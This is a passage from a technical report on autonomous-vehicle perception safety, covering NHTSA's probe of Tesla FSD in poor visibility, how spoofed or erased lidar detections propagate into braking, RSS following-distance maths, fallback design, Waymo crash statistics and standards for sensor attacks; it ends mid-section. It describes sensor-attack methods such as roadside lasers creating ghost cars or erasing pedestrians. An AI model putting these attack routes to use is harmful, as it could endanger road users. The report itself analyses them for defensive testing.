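Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. An earlier warning might have given the driver time to brake and avoid the crash, or only to reduce the impact speed. Nine crashes is also a very small sample. Even if they were typical, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 70% at 95% confidence. Tesla's analysis does not indicate that the update would have helped in the other six.

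NHTSA notes that on an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The claim needs test data, and the capability would not help with fog or dust, which weaken the light before it reaches the lens.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, several of which would supply the figures that any assessment of a runtime check needs:

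- the system's detection and classification distances and its speed accuracy in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages
- the visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise
- the true and false positives and negatives of two versions of Tesla's vision failsafe, with their thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their data

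NHTSA also asks whether updates since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real events. This is the threshold trade-off in a deployed product, where a higher threshold makes the car more pleasant to drive but leaves more errors undetected.

Detecting degraded data is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and for any studies of their effect on drivers. The agency believes the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

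In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA says the document appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) guesses from the title that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but the title would suit other contents too.

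### Tesla's position and the current status

Tesla generally answers that the driver remains responsible. Malay Mail reports that the company describes FSD as assistance that requires drivers to pay attention and intervene if needed. In a separate FSD investigation, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system can't drive the car by itself.

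NHTSA has questioned how this fits with Tesla's publicity. Topka (2025), who directs the agency's defect investigations, emailed Tesla to point out that its owner's manuals require hands on the wheel and constant attention. She asked the company to reconcile that with its public statements about reducing the need for driver attention. In the July letter, NHTSA lists 15 more examples, including a Tesla post saying FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each matches what the system has demonstrated.

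In messages that Electrek published, Musk accepted that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that none existed when Tesla dropped radar.

Little of Tesla's detailed defence is public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked to keep marked parts of its first response confidential. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later response, so no public version exists. Tesla may therefore have evidence in its favour that nobody outside the investigation can assess.

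Tesla's answers to the July letter were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, driver alerts and false braking. The answers on detection distances, alert timing, the softened warning and the failsafe's error counts were still due in August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, describes the investigation as still under way.

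## Carrying perception errors through to the driving decision

An error that gets past the runtime checks is harmful only if it changes how the car brakes or steers. Some errors disappear before they affect the driving decision, such as a ghost object that appears in one frame and never becomes a track. Others grow because the prediction stage projects a small error several seconds into the future.

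Zhang and colleagues surveyed 121 papers and used a System Error Propagation Graph to trace these routes for the attacks covered. Each node is an attack, an error in one part of the driving system, or a physical result such as a collision. Each arrow is labelled with a condition that must hold for the error to spread from one node to the next. Two experts independently drew the graph for each attack, then compared versions and resolved the differences.

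### From ghost car to hard braking

Suppose a lidar spoofer creates a ghost car. The lidar detector reports it but the camera shows an empty road, so the ghost car reaches the planner only if the lidar outweighs the camera when their outputs are fused.

A spoofed "ghost" vehicle can cause hard braking without appearing close to the car, where modern lidars are hardest to fool. Suppose the ghost appears 30 m ahead in the neighbouring lane, 3.5 m to the side, and drifts towards the car's lane at 1.2 m/s. The tracker links the false detections into a moving vehicle. The prediction stage extends this movement over three seconds and places the ghost in the car's path, so the planner brakes hard.

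Causing a false prediction this way requires a sustained error, although tracking can bridge short gaps. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, sustaining an error over six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. Removal attacks must also persist, because trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection.

The effect also depends on the traffic scene. A hidden stop sign causes a crash only if someone is crossing, and a delayed detection matters only at certain relative speeds. The share of frames in which an attack fools a detector is therefore a poor estimate of how often the attack would cause a collision.

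Sensor fusion is the least tested step. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey's table, researchers had evaluated only four against a system that fuses sensors. The other 55 might still work against such a system, but nobody has shown that the errors they cause would persist when a second sensor contradicts them.

The design of the driving software can also stop a perception error from affecting the driving decision. Apollo uses its neural path predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and makes no prediction for objects that barely move. In one physical attack, objects placed around a parked car made a prediction model expect the car to move, but Apollo would not have made that prediction.

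Zhang and colleagues tried three other routes on recorded nuScenes data:

- They switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's track, and the new one had too little history for a prediction.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second, and the fused detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.
- They shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the predictor wrongly expected another vehicle to accelerate towards it.

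These illustrations use recordings, so no car reacts. The graph shows that a route exists but gives no probability for it. When 15 security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they knew well, only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty.

### Six misses in a row

Suppose a tracker deletes an object after six successive misses. If the detector misses 10% of frames independently, the probability of six misses in a row is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If an attack causes misses in 96% of frames, as the lidar attack at 60 km/h did between 30 and 20 m, the probability is 0.96⁶, or 78%. Six frames take 0.6 seconds at ten frames per second, and a car at 60 km/h travels 10 m in that time.

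The 78% holds only if the misses under attack are also independent. If they cluster, the probability of six in a row is higher, up to 96%.

*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) uses the average number of frames until the first detection, which is one divided by the detection rate if frames are independent. A detector that finds a pedestrian in 90% of frames needs 1.1 frames on average. One that finds her in 4% of frames needs 25, or 2.5 seconds, during which the car travels 42 m.

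The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the overall detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that it detected only intermittently. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate only until that rate reached about 75%, while the length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect. Over ten seconds, a detector with 25 scattered misses could therefore be safer than one with ten misses all within one second.

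Keeping lost objects in the tracker for longer would cover more gaps in detection, but it would also prolong the effect of false objects created by an attack. If the tracker keeps every lost object for three seconds, a car at 60 km/h will travel another 50 m after the attack ends before the false object is removed.

A similar trade-off applies to accepting new objects. Requiring a detection to persist for several frames before the car brakes filters out random noise well but only delays a persistent attacker. Suppose the rule requires three successive frames. If random false detections occur at a given spot in 1% of frames, three in a row happen there about once in 28 hours. A spoofed object that the detector accepts in half of all frames, roughly the rate in the *ATLAS* simulations, has a 51% chance of meeting the requirement within one second and a 79% chance within two.

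### The gap to the car ahead

If the system does detect the vehicle ahead, it can allow for errors in distance and speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driving-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its minimum following distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

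or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the car's own speed, u the speed of the car ahead and ρ the response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes at B while the car behind accelerates at a during its response time and then brakes at b.

With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 6 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², the distance is

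10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22.0 m.

Suppose the measured gap may be 1.5 m too long, the most an attacker could hide from the five-sigma check, and the measured speed of the car ahead may be 1 m/s too high. That car may then really be travelling at 19 m/s, which raises the required distance to 24.4 m. With the range error added, the measured gap must be at least 25.9 m.

A larger error in speed is more serious. If a spoofed radar shows the car ahead travelling at 24 m/s when its true speed is 20 m/s, the formula gives a required distance of only 11 m, half of what the automated car needs.

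*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the RSS distance rules for cars travelling in the same and opposite directions. The proofs concern true speeds and distances, but *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, notes that perception errors can make the values the car uses wrong. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of the rules that allows for uncertainty by considering every scene consistent with the sensor data at a chosen confidence level. The car may then take only actions that are safe in all of those scenes.

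Road conditions can make the braking assumptions wrong. If a wet surface cuts the car's own braking from 6 to 3 m/s² while the car ahead is still on dry road, the required distance rises from 22 to 59 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that few people would want to use a car that always kept the distance needed in the worst case, such as on an icy hill. The car therefore has to estimate the road's grip, and this estimate can also be wrong.

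A small error in position can also put an object in the wrong lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car has to start braking at 3 m/s², but if it is on the roadside, the car hardly needs to brake. A sideways error of 5 m, only 3.3% of the distance, can make one case look like the other.

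Most importantly, the formula cannot account for an object the system has missed. Without a detection, there is no distance or speed to enter, so a wider margin for sensor error doesn't help. The car may hit an undetected vehicle even while keeping the correct distance from every vehicle it has detected.

### The speed that visibility allows

The car can reduce the danger from objects beyond its detection range by driving slowly enough to stop within that range. If it detects a stationary object at 30 m with an error of up to 2 m, it has 28 m in which to respond and brake. With the same response time and braking, the highest safe speed v satisfies

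0.5v + v²/12 = 28,

which gives 15.6 m/s, or about 56 km/h. This assumes that the car holds its speed during the half-second response. If it were still accelerating at 2 m/s², as the RSS formula allows, the limit would be 53 km/h.

Thirty metres is a realistic distance in fog. At a visibility of 100 m, the earlier estimate of a lidar's detection range for a dark coat was 31 to 40 m. The table repeats the calculation for other distances and for a slippery road.

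| Detection distance | Speed limit, braking at 6 m/s² | Speed limit, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 43 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 30 m | 56 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 50 m | 76 km/h | 64 km/h |
| 80 m | 100 km/h | 83 km/h |

On a road too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming car at the same speed needs half the available distance to stop. The limit at 30 m then falls from 56 to 37 km/h.

These limits depend on the distance at which the system reliably detects the hardest relevant object. A range measured with reflective cars would overstate how far away the system can detect pedestrians in dark clothes. The limits also don't help against a removal attack, because the system classifies 80 m of road as visible and empty, and the car drives accordingly.

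RSS also has a rule about hidden areas, but it doesn't require the car to prepare for everything that might emerge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not step into its path, because otherwise it could hardly drive along a city street. The rule determines who is responsible for a crash, so a designer who wants to avoid hitting a child has to make the car drive more slowly beside parked cars than the rule requires.

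### False braking and missed braking

Braking for an object that isn't there can cause a crash. Suppose an automated car at 20 m/s brakes to a stop at 6.5 m/s², and a human driver follows 24 m behind at the same speed. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car needs 6 m more than it has to stop, so it hits the first at about 32 km/h. If the automated car had braked at 3 m/s², the driver behind could have stopped in time.

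Missing a real object is usually worse than braking for one that isn't there. With the response time and braking assumed earlier, a car at 20 m/s needs 43 m to stop. If it detects a stationary object 0.6 seconds too late to stop in time, it hits the object at 12 m/s (43 km/h). The missed object may also be a pedestrian, whereas the people in a false-braking crash are inside cars designed to absorb an impact.

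Under the rule used earlier for detection thresholds, if a designer judges a missed object to be 50 times as harmful as a false stop, the car should brake for anything at least 2% likely to be real. The ratio changes with traffic. On an empty road, a false stop does little harm, so the car can brake on weaker evidence than it would need if a truck were close behind.

Makers of conventional emergency braking systems make the opposite choice. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that these systems brake abruptly in the last seconds before a crash, so their makers accept more missed objects in exchange for very few false alarms. It proposes braking earlier and more smoothly, which would make false alarms less dangerous and allow a more sensitive threshold. But gentle braking requires detecting objects from farther away. Including the response time, stopping from 20 m/s takes 77 m at 3 m/s² and 43 m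 at 6 m/s², so gentle braking is not an option in fog.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) measured missed and false braking by a backup brake in simulation. When the car ahead braked, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, mostly or entirely at low speed behind a stopped vehicle. It also braked needlessly in four of 18 harmless cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 48%. When another road user crossed the car's path, the monitor braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, missing 24%, and braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials. It missed so many partly because it waits for several consecutive scans before braking, which keeps false alarms near 1%. That miss rate may be acceptable for a last resort behind a good main system, but it is far too high for a car's only protection.

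Missed and false detections can also be scored by the manoeuvres they make necessary. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a detector missed a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane for 38 frames of a nuScenes recording. Avoiding the vehicle by braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s², the highest value on the scale, but steering around it would have required a sideways acceleration of only 0.5 m/s². Steering would work only if the neighbouring lane were free and the car detected the vehicle in time.

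In the same recording, a ghost that called for braking of only 1.46 m/s² lasted 24 frames, or 12 seconds at two labelled frames per second. Braking at that rate for 12 seconds would slow a car by 17.5 m/s, enough to stop it from city speed. A metric that scores each frame separately would have rated this ghost as minor.

The probability that an error matters is harder to establish. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) multiplies the rate of perception misses by the share of driving in which a miss would be dangerous. If a severe miss occurs once in 100 hours and would be dangerous in 1% of driving, the car fails once in 10,000 hours. The calculation assumes that misses are as likely at safe moments as at dangerous ones. An attacker would choose a dangerous moment, so multiplying by 1% would understate the risk.

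### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how wrong the perception system may be in a given situation. Suppose x is the true state, such as the distance to an obstacle, and h is the perception system's estimate. The contract gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each x. A safety proof then needs two facts:

1. Under the stated conditions, h always lies in M(x).
2. The controller keeps the car safe for every estimate in M(x).

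For example, a contract might allow the reported distance to be off by up to 10% of the true distance. If the system reports 40 m, the true distance lies between 36.4 and 44.4 m, and the car should brake as though the distance were 36.4 m. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts this way. Its method infers the set of possible states from the observations at runtime, then acts on the riskiest of them.

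Researchers can prove the controller's side of the contract mathematically, but they have to check the perception side against recorded data, because a neural network's errors depend on light, weather and surroundings in ways nobody can fully describe. The proof of safety is therefore only as reliable as those tests.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applied the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, and identified conditions under which the system might become unsafe, such as a low sun. Such conditions could define the limits of a car's operational design domain, provided the car can recognise when they occur.

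A contract for driving also has to cover detection, for instance by requiring the system to report every pedestrian within 30 m. Otherwise, the system could miss a pedestrian without exceeding any limit on distance errors. If an attacker removes a pedestrian within that range from the lidar data, the system breaks the detection requirement, and the proof then offers no protection.

Other methods change the car's path to get better information. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans routes through places where the perception error should be small. On a benchmark for one-tenth-scale cars with lidar, it kept 100% of runs safe, compared with the 93% reported for an earlier method. Its safety guarantee requires a valid upper limit on the error, as a contract does.

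*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) instead accounts for missed detections. It assigns a probability of detecting a hazard at each distance, so the more measurements a robot takes without detecting one, the more likely it is that the way ahead is clear. A car could slow down at a junction to capture more frames. If each frame has a 50% chance of revealing a cyclist, five independent frames leave about a 3% chance of missing the cyclist. But frames captured in the same fog or under the same attack may not be independent, so five may reveal no more than one.

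### Choosing a fallback

When the car no longer trusts its perception, stopping at once may be the wrong response. A stop from 20 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes ten seconds and 100 m. If the car last reliably saw only 50 m of free road, it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder to stop within that distance. A car that hands over to its driver needs a usable view for longer, since at 30 m/s it travels 300 m in the ten seconds a distracted person might take to respond.

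If some sensors still work, the car can slow to the speed they support. According to the earlier table, a car whose remaining sensors detect objects reliably at 50 m could continue at up to 76 km/h on a dry road. Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping in a live lane, and it gives the car time to reach a safer place.

A backup perception system can introduce false detections of its own. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several architectures in tests where only the second perception channel reported an object that wasn't there. A car with a single channel was unaffected. Two designs that responded with a fixed intervention braked severely and interrupted the trip more often. Designs that could choose among alternative manoeuvres did better, though one of the tests still involved fairly hard braking.

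An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. Jamming a lidar is easy to detect, but if detection always leads to a stop, the attacker can block a road by switching on a transmitter. An attacker can also exploit an overcautious planner even when perception is correct. Zhang and colleagues describe research that found roadside positions where ordinary objects made planners brake or detour. They suggest that spoofed objects there could do the same, and that a series of attacks might hold a car at a junction indefinitely.

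*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensing error should count as a failure only if it affects the car's ability to follow its safety rules. This criterion excludes harmless errors, such as missing an object 50 m off the road, but it can also exclude errors that change how the car drives. A falsely detected object closer to the road can stop a car whose planner is more cautious than its safety rules require, so a tester has to check how the planner responds.

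Ignoring the alarms would be worse, because the attacker could then hide a pedestrian. A graded response limits what the attacker gains, since jamming one sensor slows the car instead of stopping it. Leaving the area also helps. The Autoware test vehicle stood still in front of a ghost wall throughout the attack, but a car that can creep forward using its other sensors may get out of the beam.

### Closed-loop results from 2025 and 2026

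The most detailed recent study of braking under attack is *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, by Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025). They simulated a car with lidar, a simple tracker, adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. They modelled attacks by altering the list of detected objects instead of simulating lasers. In 720 runs without an attack, they report no collisions in the four scenarios they list.

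| Error | Scenario | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead disappears for more than 0.4 seconds | Highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
| Ghost appears | Highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20% | Highway | Braking 0.5 seconds late on average |
| Detections flicker from frame to frame | Several | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

The collisions happened after the missing car reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment, so braking started 0.6 seconds late on average. Almost three quarters of the ghosts that caused emergency braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

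Ganiuly and colleagues then added safeguards without changing the perception system. Requiring an object to persist for three frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. A fallback that slowed the car whenever detections became unstable reduced the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and lengthened trips by 6.8%. The three-frame rule also delays the response to real obstacles, an effect they did not report separately. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 30 m/s moves another 6 m while it waits for the two extra frames.

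The percentages may be unreliable because some of the baseline figures conflict. Emergency braking was set to start when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away and reportedly started in 6.1% of normal runs, yet the shortest time to collision in those runs was 1.6 seconds. Baseline braking was reported as never exceeding 6.0 m/s², but also as exceeding 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of cases. The preprint also doesn't name the simulator. The mechanism is still credible, since lost tracking history delayed the response in Tempe too.

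*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested attacks on data that vehicles share with one another, using the CARLA simulator. When the attack shifted a neighbouring vehicle's reported position into the car's lane, the car braked on a clear road. Shifting a stopped vehicle's reported position out of the lane delayed braking in four of ten cases, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left, about 60 cm from impact. A defence called PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs. Because the attacker falsified messages, the results don't measure how often attacks on a car's own sensors would succeed, but they show that this kind of position error can affect braking.

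End-to-end models have no object list to corrupt, so closed-loop tests matter even more for them. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that combine images, language and actions, and found that error in the planned path alone did not capture the effect on safety. Some deviations replaced one kind of accident with another. One model, Alpamayo 1.5, often left the road without any attack, so the attack's contribution to off-road incidents was hard to measure.

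A single driving score can hide the difference between false and missed braking. *AD²* (2026) evaluates attacks on end-to-end driving with a common CARLA measure, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score. A car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as a car that harms no one but stops permanently halfway because of a phantom obstacle. Testers need to report collisions and unnecessary stops separately, both with and without an attack.

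## Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

A test record without a collision supports only a limited claim, because a rare failure may not have happened yet. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is exp(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. Therefore, n hours without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour, a result called the rule of three.

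To show that perception errors cause a dangerous failure less than once in ten million hours, a company needs 30 million hours of driving without such a failure, which would take 1,000 cars driving 20 hours a day about four years. One failure raises the requirement to 47 million hours, and two raise it to 63 million. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, sets targets for random hardware failures of one in ten million hours at its second-highest grade and one in 100 million at its highest.

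The rule also assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same. Strictly speaking, an update that changes the detector resets the count to zero. Each driving condition also needs its own count. If 1% of the 30 million hours were in dense fog, those 300,000 hours can't support a failure rate in fog below one in 100,000 hours.

### From RAND's calculation to current mileage

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same statistics to road deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before driverless cars went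 into service.

A decade later, Waymo has nearly reached that distance in service, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It does not list deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison in its cities. Instead, it compares its crashes that involved injuries or airbag deployment with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The table gives crashes with any reported injury.

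| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

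Waymo's rate varies less than twofold between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so the percentages depend heavily on the benchmark. The benchmark includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police, a national figure that may not fit each city. Without this correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

The published 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death corresponds to about three crashes, where the human rate predicts 58. Chance alone could hardly explain the difference, and even if Waymo was lucky, the true reduction is probably at least 85%. The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo had no such crash in Atlanta and lists a 100% reduction there, but by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 0.35 crashes per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22.

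Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the underlying data for others to check. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applies the same method to 56.7 million miles. The results are good evidence that the service causes fewer injuries than human drivers do on the same streets.

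The crash data are less informative about perception. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. It pools all software and hardware releases, including those from before the sixth-generation sensors. The cars can also request help from a remote human in interpreting an unusual scene. And a car can overlook a pedestrian many times without hitting one, so a low crash rate doesn't show how often cars overlook pedestrians.

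Front-to-rear crashes between vehicles give a hint about false braking, because unnecessary stops would add to them. They show the smallest statistically significant reduction in injuries, with 88 crashes against 169 expected, but the published totals don't separate the cases in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind.

Waymo decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. It does not use these figures to make that decision.

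### Simulation and fault injection

Testers can avoid much of the driving by splitting a rare failure into parts that are easier to measure. Fault injection means introducing an error into a running system to see what happens, for instance by deleting a pedestrian from the list of detected objects for 0.6 seconds.

If the detector loses a visible pedestrian for that long less than once in 1,000 hours, and fewer than one in 10,000 such gaps leads to a collision, then these gaps cause less than one collision in ten million hours. Supporting the first figure takes 3,000 hours of labelled driving without a gap, and supporting the second takes 30,000 simulated gaps without a collision. Each figure still has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so confidence in the combined figure is only about 90%.

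That is far less than 30 million hours, but the simulated gaps must occur in the same conditions as real ones. If the detector tends to lose track of people at dusk on crowded crossings, injecting gaps at random times will make it look safer than it is.

Rare-event sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then corrects for the change. If situation x has probability f(x) on the road and g(x) in the simulator, the estimated crash probability is

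p = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ),

where N is the number of runs and the sum includes only the runs that end in a crash. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000 on the road, but in half of the simulated ones. Each crash after hard braking then counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 20 out of 10,000 runs end this way, the estimate is four crashes in ten million encounters. Ordinary sampling would need 50 million runs to produce 20 crashes.

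The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the tester knows which encounters are dangerous. In this example, about 5,000 runs had no hard braking and no crash. By the rule of three, those runs alone cannot rule out a crash rate of one in 1,700 ordinary encounters, which is far higher than the rate just calculated. The tester therefore needs other evidence that ordinary encounters are safe.

In a well-known example, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and corrected for how rarely real drivers do so. They tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic, so 30 million hours of testing would take between 300 and 30,000 hours.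 But the car's sensors did not have to detect the simulated vehicles, so the speedup applies mainly to testing the car's driving decisions.

Testing perception in simulation requires a model of the sensors. If that model is wrong, more runs only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. For example, if the simulated lidar misses a person in a dark coat in fog once in 10,000 encounters and the real one does so once in 100, the calculated risk from such misses is 100 times too low. Treating camera and radar misses as independent also makes the calculated risk too low, because bad weather can make both sensors miss the same object.

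Checking the sensor model takes real data. To confirm a simulated miss rate of one in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 real encounters in the same conditions without a miss. Collecting them takes far less than 30 million hours of driving, and the team can stage many of them on a track. Corruption benchmarks can't replace this check, because most of their severity levels have no physical units.

### Why clean mileage is no evidence about attackers

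Thirty million hours without a failure provide no evidence about how a vehicle would handle an attack that nobody attempted. To apply the rule of three to attacks, n would have to be the number of attempted attacks, which is unknown for driving on public roads and may be zero. Waymo's published figures don't include a count of attempted sensor attacks.

Even a reliable count of spoofing attempts would soon be out of date. After someone publishes a working method, attempts could rise from none to many within weeks, and all cars with the same sensor would be vulnerable.

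A claim about attacks needs to state that an attacker within a specified distance, with specified equipment and knowledge, can't cause a specified harm. Such a claim doesn't depend on how often people attack, and its limits are definite, so a test can refute it.

### A claim about one roadside lidar attack

Take a driverless taxi with cameras, radar and lidar that operates at up to 60 km/h. Its developer might claim:

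> In dry weather, by day or night, an attacker with one laser unit at the roadside, up to 150 m away, succeeds in at most 1% of attempts to make the car hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have avoided. The unit is at most twice as powerful as any in published road tests. The attacker knows the lidar model and all its defences.

The distance in the claim is somewhat greater than the 110 m from which researchers have aimed such equipment at a moving car. The claim covers attackers with full knowledge of the lidar because an attacker can buy the same model and study it. The limit on laser power is the weakest part of the claim, since an attacker may need only more money to get a more powerful laser.

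The claim would need at least these tests:

1. On a bench, attack the production lidar with every known removal method, at increasing power up to the limit. Measure the share of points lost and the width of the affected sector.
2. On a closed track, drive the lidar past the equipment at 10 to 60 km/h, and record the distances at which the detector misses a dummy pedestrian with and without the attack.
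3. Replay the measured losses in simulation for thousands of combinations of attacker position, timing and pedestrian movement, and pick out the most dangerous.
4. Let the complete car drive itself through those cases on the track, with a soft dummy in dark clothing. Include an unlit road at night, where the camera gives the least help.
5. Give an independent team that knows the design several months to find a better attack within the limits.

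The claim is false if the car hits the dummy in one of these cases, does so again when the team repeats the test, and stops in matching runs without the attack. A repeatable failure matters much more here than in a mileage record because an attacker can recreate the conditions. If the car hits the dummy once in 300 runs and the collision doesn't recur, the attack's success rate could still be as high as 1.6%. The claim would then be unsupported but not refuted, and the team would need more runs.

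Three hundred runs without a collision would show that this particular attack succeeds in less than 1% of attempts. They would not rule out a better attack that neither team thought of. The claim therefore needs an expiry rule, such as a review whenever someone demonstrates an attack beyond the claim's limits. For example, a claim limited to the 15 m and 5 km/h that researchers had reached before 2025 could have been true yet offered no protection against the next published attack.

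A car that stopped abruptly at every disturbance would also pass these tests. So the developer needs a second claim about false braking, for instance that the same attacker can't make the car brake harder than 3 m/s² on a clear road.

Published research covers only part of this programme. The lidar tests at 60 km/h roughly match the second step, but a human drove the car, and the tests with automated driving used much lower speeds.

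### How the standards divide the causes

A car can miss the same pedestrian for several reasons, and different documents apply to each.

| Why the car misses the pedestrian | Document that applies |
|---|---|
| A component in the lidar fails | ISO 26262, on faults in electronics and software |
| Fog weakens the echo | ISO 21448, on performance limits when nothing is broken |
| An intruder alters the lidar's software | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155, on cyber security |
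| A roadside laser erases her from the scan | Not clearly any of them |
| A mirror diverts the lidar's beams | Not clearly any of them |

Under ISO 21448, developers should look for hazardous conditions, such as fog or low sun, and reduce the risk from both known and unknown ones. They set the acceptable level of remaining risk themselves and have to justify it. The standard fits sensor noise well, but it excludes cybersecurity threats, so it may not cover glare from an attacker's lamp even though it covers the same glare from the sun.

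ISO/SAE 21434 explains how to identify threats, rate them and choose protections. One of its methods rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it requires, so a claim about an attacker's capabilities would fit easily into the analysis. The standard does not list the sensor attacks a car must withstand.

### What UN Regulation 155 covers

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cyber security a condition of vehicle approval in countries that apply it. Manufacturers need a certified security management system and must assess risks, test their protections and report on new attacks at least once a year. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle.

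The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A laser aimed at a lidar is arguably such a threat, since it acts on the lidar's detector. The definition less clearly covers a sticker on a stop sign, which doesn't touch any component of the car, or a mirror, which leaves the lidar working as designed.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, along with protections against them. Its entry on spoofing covers messages, such as those from other vehicles or navigation satellites, and the car must verify that they are authentic. A lidar can't verify an echo from a pedestrian this way, because the echo carries no digital signature.

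Two other entries come closer:

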